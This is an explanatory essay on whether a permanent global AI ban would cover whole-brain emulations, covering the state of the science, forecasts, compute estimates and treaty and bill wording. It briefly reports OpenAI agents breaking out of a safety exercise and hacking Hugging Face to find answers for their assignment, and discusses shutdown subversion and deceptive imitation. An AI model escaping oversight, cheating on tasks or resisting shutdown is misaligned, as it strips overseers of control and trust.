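# Whole-brain emulation under a permanent global ban on AI

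## What is a whole-brain emulation, and why must an AI ban decide about it?

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer program that reproduces how one particular brain works in enough detail to behave as that person would, even over long periods. Nobody has built one, for a human or any other animal. The idea became a research programme in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

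Some people who fear advanced AI want a permanent global ban on the dangerous kinds. An emulation would be hard to classify under such a ban. It would be software with at least human intelligence, running on the same sort of chips as the forbidden systems, but it would also remember a childhood. Whoever drafts the ban has to decide which of these facts should determine whether it covers emulations.

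### Emulations, simulations and imitations

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, however, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore ordinary AI rather than a borderline case, however good the imitation.

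Brain models with frozen connections are harder to classify. Brains learn and remember by changing the connections between neurons, a process called plasticity. A program could contain every neuron of a scanned brain, correctly wired, but keep each connection at the strength it had when scanned. It might answer like the person for a while, but it would never learn the name of anyone new, so it fails the "over long periods" part of the definition. Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, lists plasticity among the parts any emulation needs. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he adds the wiring, accurate neural activity, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model of any animal has all of these parts.

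A partial emulation reproduces some brain mechanism, such as the cortex's learning rule, without reproducing a person. It is closer to AI engineering than to copying a person, and it has its own dangers.

The word "particular" in the definition matters too. Schons expects the first human-scale models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. A generic model might be a mind, but it would not be a copy of any particular person.

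### Scanning and the functional model

Making an emulation requires a scan and a functional model. The scan records the structure of a particular brain, above all which neurons connect and how strongly. A complete map of those connections is called a connectome. The functional model is the set of rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time. These rules describe brains in general, so an emulation needs the scan to represent a particular brain and the rules to simulate its activity.

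Scanning a brain at the resolution emulation needs works only on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct it where it has broken one neuron into pieces or run two together. According to Schons, this correction takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the connections between neurons. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

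Emulating a human brain by this route is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 16,000 identified cells in it and say that people have fully proofread 104 of them. They put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and $100 for recent larval zebrafish work. Schons calculates that the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

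The functional model is probably the harder half. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a wiring map can't supply it. Two connections that look alike under the microscope can behave differently, depending on which receptor proteins they contain and how those proteins are arranged. The effect of an incoming signal also depends on the receiving cell's ion channels and branching shape, and on the chemical state of the brain at that moment. Recorded activity doesn't determine these hidden parameters either, because many different settings produce the same activity.

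Kording and colleagues propose using machine learning to predict how the brain's cells and connections behave from their structure. Researchers would stimulate a piece of living tissue in controlled ways, record how it responds, then image the same piece with its molecules labelled. With enough of these paired recordings and images, covering hundreds of classes of cell and connection, a model could learn to make the prediction for any scan. Nobody would then have to record a whole living human brain, which may never be possible. But the paired data don't exist yet. Kording and colleagues suggest testing the method on the retina first, and accept that if it fails even there, the programme fails.

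A prior question is whether a dead brain's structure contains the person at all. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Respondents gave a median chance of 40% that a perfectly preserved brain, combined with recordings of living activity only from other members of the same species, could in theory yield an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory. The median rose to 62% with recordings from the same individual. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but answers clustered near 10% and 75%, so this figure reflects a split more than a shared opinion.

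### Where the science stood in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome since 1986. Computer models of the worm now reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, but they aren't emulations, mostly because researchers lack the data. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons, for minutes, in an animal that can't move. When the worm crawls freely, it twists faster than current software can follow, and the share drops below a third. No one has yet emulated the worm, and critics often cite this as proof that the whole idea is hopeless. Schons replies, fairly, that the worm is unusually hard to record.

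A simulated fruit fly got much more attention in March 2026. The startup Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company called it a complete brain emulation. After a few days of publicity, the company published a far more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron is a very simple model that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes taste and touch signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body. The fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust lands on it, and eats.

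Over 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a real fly's brain, but Eon Systems' model uses only a handful. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs, and the team chose the links between brain and body by hand. The team calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". The model's connections are fixed, and it largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems concedes that the model doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

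The next fly result came on 3 September 2026, when a consortium published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Its members had first unveiled the connectome the previous autumn in Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the first fly map to join the brain to the nerve cord through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs, the stretch that Eon had to fill in by hand. But it is a wiring diagram, not a running simulation.

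In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer, matching the human brain on both counts. But they derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can't detect individual connections. To save computer memory, the program recomputes connections from a rule when it needs them, whereas a copy of a person would have to store the connections a scanner had measured. The simulator contains nobody's memories, but it may work well for research on brain disorders, which is its intended use.

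The backers of Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which launched on 2 November 2026, want a "digital twin" of the human brain, but the project will train an AI model rather than emulate a brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train the model on it. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) explains that the scanners see detail of about a millimetre, while a second technique records events millisecond by millisecond. The cubic millimetre of human cortex described above held some 16,000 cells. The team hopes that matching both kinds of recording, plus behaviour, will yield a model finer than its data. Even if that works, the result will be a trained neural network that predicts brain activity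 across people, and therefore AI. The project had only just begun and had no results yet.

### When one might arrive

The main forecasts lie almost eighty years apart. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons could come in three to eight years. If it does, his optimistic guesses are a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He allows that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His forecast is for a generic human emulation, and he calls a copy of a specific individual, with memories and personality, "another step up the speculation ladder". His budget for the human emulation is also optimistic, because his own extrapolation from current costs puts the first human connectome alone at about a hundred billion dollars.

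The neuroscientists in the survey expected emulation much later. Their median date for a human emulation was 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. They gave 2045 for the worm and 2065 for the mouse. These dates need some caution, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues got replies from only 12% of the memory specialists they contacted and 7% of the other neuroscientists. Respondents also had to pick from a fixed list of dates, where 2125 fell between 2095 and 2150, so the median is only roughly "early next century". But the survey asked about a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's, which is closer to a true emulation than what Schons has in mind. That difference probably explains part of the gap between his estimate and theirs.

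Other sources give dates between these or earlier. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a "functional digital twin" of the human brain at its twenty-year horizon. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the 2008 roadmap gave a 50% chance of emulation by 2064.

AI could bring all of these dates forward, and it has already sped up one part of the work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool that cuts proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million. Schons still doubts that AI will shorten the whole schedule much, because the pipeline has dozens of steps that must happen in order, chemistry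 limits the speed of many of them, and the hands-on skills take years to learn. This argument seems right for the tissue work but less convincing for the functional model, where much of the difficulty lies in finding patterns in data. AI can also remove slow steps altogether. The survey closed in October 2024, so its respondents answered before most of the recent progress in AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how far AI would bring the dates forward.

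A ban would take away some of this help, and how much depends on its wording. A ban on dangerous general systems could leave a narrow tool like tracing software legal. If the ban covered tracing software too, proofreading would again cost billions of dollars. Either way, the ban would remove the chance that a superhuman AI scientist works out the functional model in a few years, so the later forecasts fit a world with a ban better than the earlier ones do. But a ban could also speed up emulation if people who want machine intelligence put their money into it instead.

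### A ban with no end date

A permanent global ban forbids people in every country to build or run AI above some level of danger, and it has no expiry date. A moratorium, by contrast, ends on a set day or once some condition holds, so its drafters can leave hard cases to whoever comes next. A permanent ban also needs an enforcer to apply it over the long term. The enforcer might be a treaty body with inspectors, a powerful state acting alone or with allies, or even an AI system that people have given the task. It will have to apply the ban's wording to machines that the drafters never saw.

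Such a ban might still be in force when the first emulation is built. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, the chance that it survives *n* years is 0.99 to the power of *n*, or about 74% after thirty years. The 1% is an assumption, and a real ban would be more likely to collapse in some decades than in others. The table shows the same calculation for a ban that starts in 2027, alongside a much more fragile ban.

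| Date | Forecast for a human-scale emulation | Ban still stands, 1% yearly risk | Ban still stands, 3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2049 | Schons, optimistic estimate | 80% | 51% |
| 2075 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 10% chance by then | 62% | 23% |
| 2099 | Schons, with fifty years added | 48% | 11% |
| 2125 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | 37% | 5% |

A durable ban may well still be in force when whole-brain emulation arrives, even on the neuroscientists' slow median estimate, though a fragile one probably won't last that long unless the optimists are right about the dates. People who want a permanent ban are aiming for a durable one, and the better they succeed, the more likely their enforcer will one day have to deal with an emulation. Before then, the enforcer will face questions about brain simulators, scanning laboratories and partial emulations.

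The simplest case is an unmodified emulation, which is one copy of a scanned person, running at about human speed, with no deliberate changes to the mind. A modified emulation has been sped up, copied many times or edited, and the right classification for an unmodified emulation may be wrong for a modified one. The enforcer could classify either kind in three ways. An emulation could be forbidden AI, so that making one is an offence and the enforcer shuts down any it finds. It could be a protected person, so that the enforcer may not switch it off, just as it may not kill the human who was scanned. Or it could belong to a new category, with its own rules about who may make one, how fast it may run, how many copies may exist and what anyone may do to it.

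## Do the AI bans proposed so far cover a brain emulation?

The simplest test case is a single unmodified emulation of an ordinary adult. Most definitions in the proposed bans on dangerous AI would cover it, even though the people drafting them are mostly thinking about language models and their successors.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworks that draft into an agreement led by the United States and China.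 The agreement has no end date, but Scher and colleagues intend it to last only until people can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Until then, anyone who made an emulation would face the same clauses as under a permanent ban.

### AI, but not superintelligence

In both versions, Article II defines AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning", or acting in the physical, social or digital world. An emulation is a computational system that plans and learns, so it is AI under this definition. There is no exception for minds that are copied rather than designed.

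Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from a US whistleblower bill and concede that it is "possibly too broad", citing spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent another kind of AI that the wording missed. Nothing suggests they were considering brain emulation.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is defined much more narrowly, as an AI whose abilities are so far beyond a human's that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An ordinary adult can't do that, and neither can an unmodified emulation of one. The central prohibition in Article I, on developing ASI "by any means", therefore doesn't directly apply to the emulation.

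However, Article II also requires the enforcer to presume that AI development is aimed at ASI if it breaks the computing limits in Article IV without authorisation. The emulation's legal position therefore depends on how much computing it uses and what the treaty counts toward those limits.

### How much computing one emulation needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail a human emulation would need, so every estimate depends on a choice of model. The more detailed of two reference models from Zanichelli and colleagues divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and updates the whole brain 10,000 times per simulated second. A human brain has about 170 trillion connections, and updating one takes about 8 arithmetic operations:

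170 trillion connections × 10,000 updates × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The neurons themselves add about 3 × 10^17, which is only 2% of the total.

The treaty rates an Nvidia H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second. The chip reaches that speed only on the dense matrix multiplication that language models use, and brain simulation is too irregular to run that way. At a more realistic 67 trillion operations a second, an emulation would need about 200,000 chips. Moving the data is an even tighter limit, because reading every connection 10,000 times a second means moving about 27 exabytes a second. This raises the estimate to between 400,000 and a million chips.

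Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the updates to their connections happen when no signal has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates each connection only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how the connection has changed since the last one. That step takes about 100 operations, so at one signal a second, each connection needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

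The reduction for the whole simulation is smaller, perhaps 10- to 50-fold, because the neurons still need an update at every step and the chips lose time fetching scattered data and passing signals to each other. The reference model also leaves out long-term learning (plasticity), and adding it roughly doubles the arithmetic and the memory. With all of this included, and with less precise 16-bit numbers where possible, the estimate is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second.

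At that point memory determines the number of chips. An inactive connection needs no arithmetic, but the program must still store its strength, its recent history and where it leads. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips is the total memory required divided by 80 gigabytes. The treaty regulates clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and the last column compares each case with that threshold.

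| What the program stores | Memory | H100 chips | Multiple of the 16-chip line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every connection, in 32-bit numbers | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | 3,906 |
| Every connection, with only the learning data in 32-bit | 4.5 petabytes | 56,250 | 3,516 |
| Every connection, mostly in 16-bit | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 2,734 |
| Some weak connections deleted | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 1,563 |
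| Most weak connections deleted | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 781 |

Rounding the last three rows gives the usual estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 625 to 2,500 times the treaty's threshold. That range is too low for an unmodified emulation, which keeps all of the brain's connections and needs roughly 44,000 to 62,500 H100-equivalents. The lower part of the range assumes that engineers can delete the weakest 50% to 90% of the connections, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works afterwards. Even if it does, removing half of somebody's connections looks like a deliberate change to the mind.

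The result is different in the treaty's own unit, the H100-equivalent, which measures speed but not memory. An engineer could build a machine with enormous memory and modest processors, which would suit an emulation and little else. At 990 trillion operations a second per unit, the emulation's arithmetic would require about 300 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is still 19 to 63 times the treaty's threshold. The treaty also lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a regulated cluster.

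A much simpler brain model might fall outside the proposed bans. Some estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities are as low as 10^15 FLOP per second, about what one H100 provides. But matching what brains can do is easier than copying a particular brain, and there is no evidence yet that a copy could run on so little computing power.

### When learning counts as training

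Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any "post-training" run above 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 must report it to the enforcer first. Whether these rules cover an emulation depends on whether its living and remembering count as a training run.

The text suggests that running a brain emulation is a training run. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using gradient-based "or other search/learning methods", and parameters as the settings that govern how information passes through a neural network. The connection strengths in an emulated brain fit the definition of parameters almost perfectly, and plasticity changes them continually.

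The definition's wording favours an enforcer that wants to count an emulation's learning as training, because it lists reinforcement learning as one kind of training, and brains do learn from reward. The operator's best reply, and a reasonable one, is that nothing is being "optimised", because the emulation's connections change in response to what happens to the person, and no engineer has adjusted them to reach a target.

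If learning counts, the limits arrive quickly.

| Limit in Article IV | FLOP | Reached at 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second | Reached at 10^18 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance report | 10^22 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Post-training ban | 10^23 | 3.9 days | 1.2 days |
| Training ban | 10^24 | 39 days | 12 days |

The longer times are probably more accurate. The higher rate includes an allowance for chips sitting idle while they wait for data, but only the operations the chips perform count under the treaty.

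Which of the treaty's two limits applies depends on whether an emulation has been through "pre-training", the stage in which a developer first sets an AI's parameters by optimising them on large datasets. An emulation's parameters come from a scan, and the learning behind them took place in a living brain. If that isn't pre-training, nothing the emulation learns can count as post-training, and the higher limit of 10^24 applies. The lower limit would clearly apply to an emulation made before the treaty began, because the treaty treats all training of older AIs as post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is meant to stop people from upgrading powerful models already in circulation. An emulation made later falls outside that purpose, so the higher limit is the more sensible reading.

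When developers count the computing for an ordinary training run, they include both running the network and adjusting it, and there is no obvious reason to treat an emulation differently. An operator who counted only the operations that change connections would get about 1.7 × 10^16 a second on a simple model of plasticity, and at that rate the emulation would take nearly two years to reach the training ban's threshold. Stopping the program every month and calling the next month a new run wouldn't help the operator much either, because the enforcer could treat every later run as post-training, which has the lower limit.

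The operator could comply by switching plasticity off, but the emulation would then form no new memories. So on a literal reading, Article IV allows an emulated adult to live for about six weeks with plasticity on, or longer with it off.

The drafters can't have wanted this. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AIs by what they can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they use computing as a proxy. The proxy is decent for language models, since more training usually produces a more capable system. It fails for an emulation, because a year of ordinary life uses a great deal of computing and only makes an adult one year older. At the lower rate, that year uses about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

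The failure matters because, once the emulation passes the limit without authorisation, Article II requires the enforcer to assume that the operator is trying to build ASI. Article XII lets any member state respond to ASI projects with "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on the hardware. These must be necessary and proportionate, and in most cases other pressure such as sanctions must come first, so a strike on one harmless emulation is very unlikely. But the operator would initially be treated like someone building a weapon, and Article II has no procedure for rebutting the assumption.

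### Running an emulation under inspection

Even if the enforcer decides that an emulation's learning doesn't count as training, the emulation would still run under heavy supervision. Article V requires every cluster above the 16-chip threshold to be in a facility that the host country has declared, and inspectors monitor how its owner uses the chips. The emulation would also be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and an emulation on ordinary AI chips would need more than that.

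Article VII is a worse fit for emulation. It lets the enforcer restrict how fast chips communicate with each other, so that a data centre can run existing AIs but can't train new ones. This works for today's language models because training needs far more communication than use does. An emulation's chips have to synchronise 10,000 times per simulated second, so a tight restriction could slow the emulated person down or stop the program. The restriction is also designed for systems that are trained and used separately, whereas a brain learns as it runs.

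Inspectors can also check an operator's account of what the chips did by rerunning the same work at their own facility. If that work was an emulation, the rerun would start a second copy of the person and put it through the same experiences. If the inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, its owner must power it off until they can.

The two versions differ most in how an operator gets permission for a large run. Under the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, an operator reports a run above 10^22 FLOP and may go ahead if the enforcer hasn't replied within 30 days. Scher and colleagues replaced this with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse. Their version also limits the run to techniques on an approved list, so the human brain's learning rules would have to be added to that list. The operator must also submit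 all the training data before the run begins. For an emulation, this would be everything it is going to see and hear, which nobody could supply in advance.

Both versions let the enforcer ask for saved copies of a model during a monitored run, evidently so that inspectors can test what a developer is building. If this clause were applied to an emulation, the operator would have to hand over a working copy of somebody's mind.

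### Research and exemptions

The treaty would affect emulation research long before anyone could run a human emulation. Article VIII designates certain subjects as "Restricted Research", including research into "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". Emulation is such a paradigm, given how broadly Article II defines AI, and the entry applies whether or not the research is dangerous. A division of the enforcer then classes each restricted subject as either Controlled, which means that governments monitor it, or Banned, which means that nobody may fund, teach or publish research on it. Brain emulation is such a small field that classing it as Banned could end it.

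Scher and colleagues' Article VIII is much narrower, restricting only research that would materially advance progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) or make the agreement harder to verify. It allows work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, as long as this doesn't push general abilities towards ASI. Most current research on worm and fly brains, and on brain scanning, would probably be legal.

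Scher and colleagues never mention whole-brain emulation or mind uploading. They come closest in their commentary on Article VIII, which lists connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that the enforcer might restrict later if those fields seemed likely to lead to ASI. They also note there that humans learn from much less data than modern AIs need, which suggests that far more efficient algorithms exist. A working emulation would contain one of these algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would probably be wary of emulation as a route to better AI, but they don't consider the emulated person.

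Their worry about detecting violations applies less well to emulation. They fear new paradigms partly because these might need far less hardware than current AI and so be hard to detect, but a faithful emulation would need tens of thousands of chips for one ordinary mind.

Under the treaty, ten of the Executive Council's 15 members (two-thirds) can authorise training above the limits for "medical technology" and for other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An emulation made from a dying patient might qualify as medical technology, and the broader category could cover any unmodified emulation that the Director-General considered safe. Scher and colleagues dropped the council vote and let the Director-General grant the exemption, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

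This clause is the most promising in either text for an emulation, but it covers only training, so the rules on chips and research would still apply. A later council might also decline to continue the permission, and an emulation that needed it to keep learning would need it for as long as it lived. The enforcer can also propose changes to the technical definitions, which might settle more firmly whether the rules cover emulations.

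### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency writes safety rules. The bill, which has not become law, would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, so other countries could adopt its definition of the term.

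*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, gives two tests for artificial superintelligence. Developing or deploying an AI system that meets either one would be illegal. The first test covers systems with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to have such abilities. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

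An unmodified emulation fails the second test about as clearly as the person it was copied from would. But it seems to pass the first, because an accurate copy of an ordinary adult matches human performance by definition. The emulation is AI far short of superintelligence under MIRI's texts, but counts as superintelligent under the Act's summary as soon as it works.

The operator could reply that "human cognitive performance" means the performance of the best humans in each field, which no single adult matches. The summary doesn't specify whose performance counts, but the words "easily be modified" weaken this reply, since an operator can change software in ways that nobody can change a brain. The operator could also argue that an emulation isn't an "artificial intelligence system", because its intelligence is a human being's and only the hardware is artificial. The summary doesn't define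 that term, and a judge might accept the argument. Relying on it would be risky, though, because individuals face up to 20 years in prison and companies face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors' other statements suggest a narrower aim. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. An emulation of an ordinary adult would not surpass human intelligence. The announcement is also plainly about AI companies losing control of their products, which has little to do with copying a person. Its main example is an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that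 the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

But the announcement adds another category, systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Most adults would resist if they learned that someone was about to switch them off. An emulation with no special access to its own computer might only be able to plead with a technician, and it is unclear whether that counts as subverting a command. The new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which for an emulation would mean editing a person so that they no longer tried to stay alive.

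The agency would also supervise the destruction of any ASI. If the first test covers emulations, this would include deleting them, and the summary lists no exception or hearing. It also doesn't address whether deletion would wrong the emulation. Axios noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and a bill's definitions often contain exceptions that a short summary omits. But if the wording is "match or exceed", the bill would have to explicitly exclude copies of human minds to keep emulations out.

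### The EU's definition and Aguirre's

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans only a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. Its definition of an AI system was written for ordinary regulation, but it would probably cover an emulation. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An emulation fits this description. The software that runs it is designed, which is probably enough, although a lawyer could object that nobody designed the emulated mind.

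If the Act covered brain emulations, most would still be legal, because it attaches the heaviest duties to particular uses and doesn't forbid a system merely for being as intelligent as a person. But an emulated person who took a job sorting applications for a recruitment firm would count as a high-risk AI system, because the Act puts software that filters job applicants in that class. The firm would have to assign a human overseer who could interrupt the emulation, even though its biological original could do the same job without one.

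Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a definition of AGI for use in a ban. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence", and he wants governments to prevent both AGI and superintelligence. Systems that lack at least one of the three properties could remain as tools.

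An emulated adult is as autonomous and general as any other adult, but it is uncertain whether its intelligence counts as "high". If "high" means the level of a competent human, the emulation has all three properties and the prohibition covers it. If it means the level of a leading expert, the answer depends on who was scanned. Aguirre wants to keep people from building machines that replace humans, and an emulation is an awkward case because it may itself be human. His approach also suggests that a developer can make a forbidden system legal by removing its autonomy, a remedy that makes sense for software but much less for a person.

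## Is an unmodified emulation safer than the AI a ban forbids?

The proposed bans cover emulations mostly through unintended wording, so whether an exemption would be safe depends on why people want a ban. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI good goals. Developers can train a system until it behaves well in tests, but that doesn't show what it would do once it was too powerful to stop. MIRI (2024) judges in its mission and strategy update that humanity's understanding of this problem falls vastly short of what smarter-than-human systems would require.

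An emulation gets its goals from a brain scan. Whatever the scanned person cared about has some physical basis in their brain, and a program must reproduce that basis to behave as they would for years. If the copy is accurate, an emulation of a kind person is kind from the start, without engineers having to work out what kindness is.

### Values by copying

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity because they "have our values". She then showed a picture of marching soldiers to make the point that our values have downsides too.

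Copying a person's brain guarantees only that the emulation has that person's values, which may be good or bad. Supporters of uploading, or turning a person into an emulation, distinguish two claims. Upload sufficiency is roughly the claim that a copy of you would be on your side, and upload necessity is the claim that only a copy would be.

| Claim | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting purely for the original's benefit. |
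| Upload necessity | For a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with them unless it is built around an emulation of them. | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor to a person unless it is an emulation. |

Weak sufficiency is easy to believe. A copy who gained enormous power would probably use some of it to keep their original safe, but a human emulation's original will be dead, because the scan needs dead tissue. The safety of everyone else depends on whether the emulation cares at least a little about other people. Most humans do, so most faithful copies would too, which is more than anyone can promise about a trained superintelligence.

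Strong sufficiency fails for many people. If someone's main wish is to be rich, their copy will want the money for itself. Even a devoted copy would diverge from a living original over the years as the two had different experiences.

If necessity were true, a permanent ban on emulation would rule out the only kind of powerful successor anyone could fully trust. The argument for necessity is that a person's values are about as complicated as their mind, and refer back to the person who holds them. A mathematician may want to spend a thousand years proving theorems, and wouldn't be satisfied if a machine proved them all for her. To work out what she would want in some new situation, a program might have to run something close to her whole mind. This doesn't seem convincing as a general rule, because parents look after their children's interests, and friends look after each other's, imperfectly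 but without running copies of them. In any case, the argument for an exemption depends only on sufficiency.

The argument that an emulation is safer also depends on it being a copy in the strict sense. Some people hope to skip the scan by training a neural network to predict a person's actions, guided by recordings of their brain activity. The result would be an imitation, and its values would be as uncertain as any other trained system's. Predicting a person is in one respect harder than being them, because a predictor has to assign probabilities to everything the person might do, while a copy only has to act. Yudkowsky has warned that training for prediction could therefore produce something smarter than the person, which imitates them as an actress plays a part.

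The functional model that Kording and colleagues propose also uses machine learning, but it learns how cells respond, while the person's character comes from the scan. So two programs could give identical answers in an interview but deserve very different amounts of trust. An enforcer would need to know how the operator made each one.

### The exit that some supporters of a ban want

MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but it would also consider it an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. Somebody would eventually have to lift the halt, and regulators may struggle to tell when that is safe. MIRI mentions an alternative from Soares, in which researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue whole-brain emulation or human cognitive enhancement. On this view, the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognise. Easier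 recognition would help regulators in practice, because a government official can't judge whether a superintelligence is friendly but can talk to an emulated person, as can that person's family.

Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that people shouldn't try to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. They would rather make some people smarter first, for example by uploading them, and leave the problem to those people. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) describes human intelligence amplification as Yudkowsky's main solution, or at least one of the main ones, once AGI has been delayed.

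More recently, the two have put their hopes in making biological humans smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that humans come "pre-aligned" and that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own mistakes reliably enough to solve alignment. It calls human enhancement the most promising of several options and doesn't mention emulation. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces.

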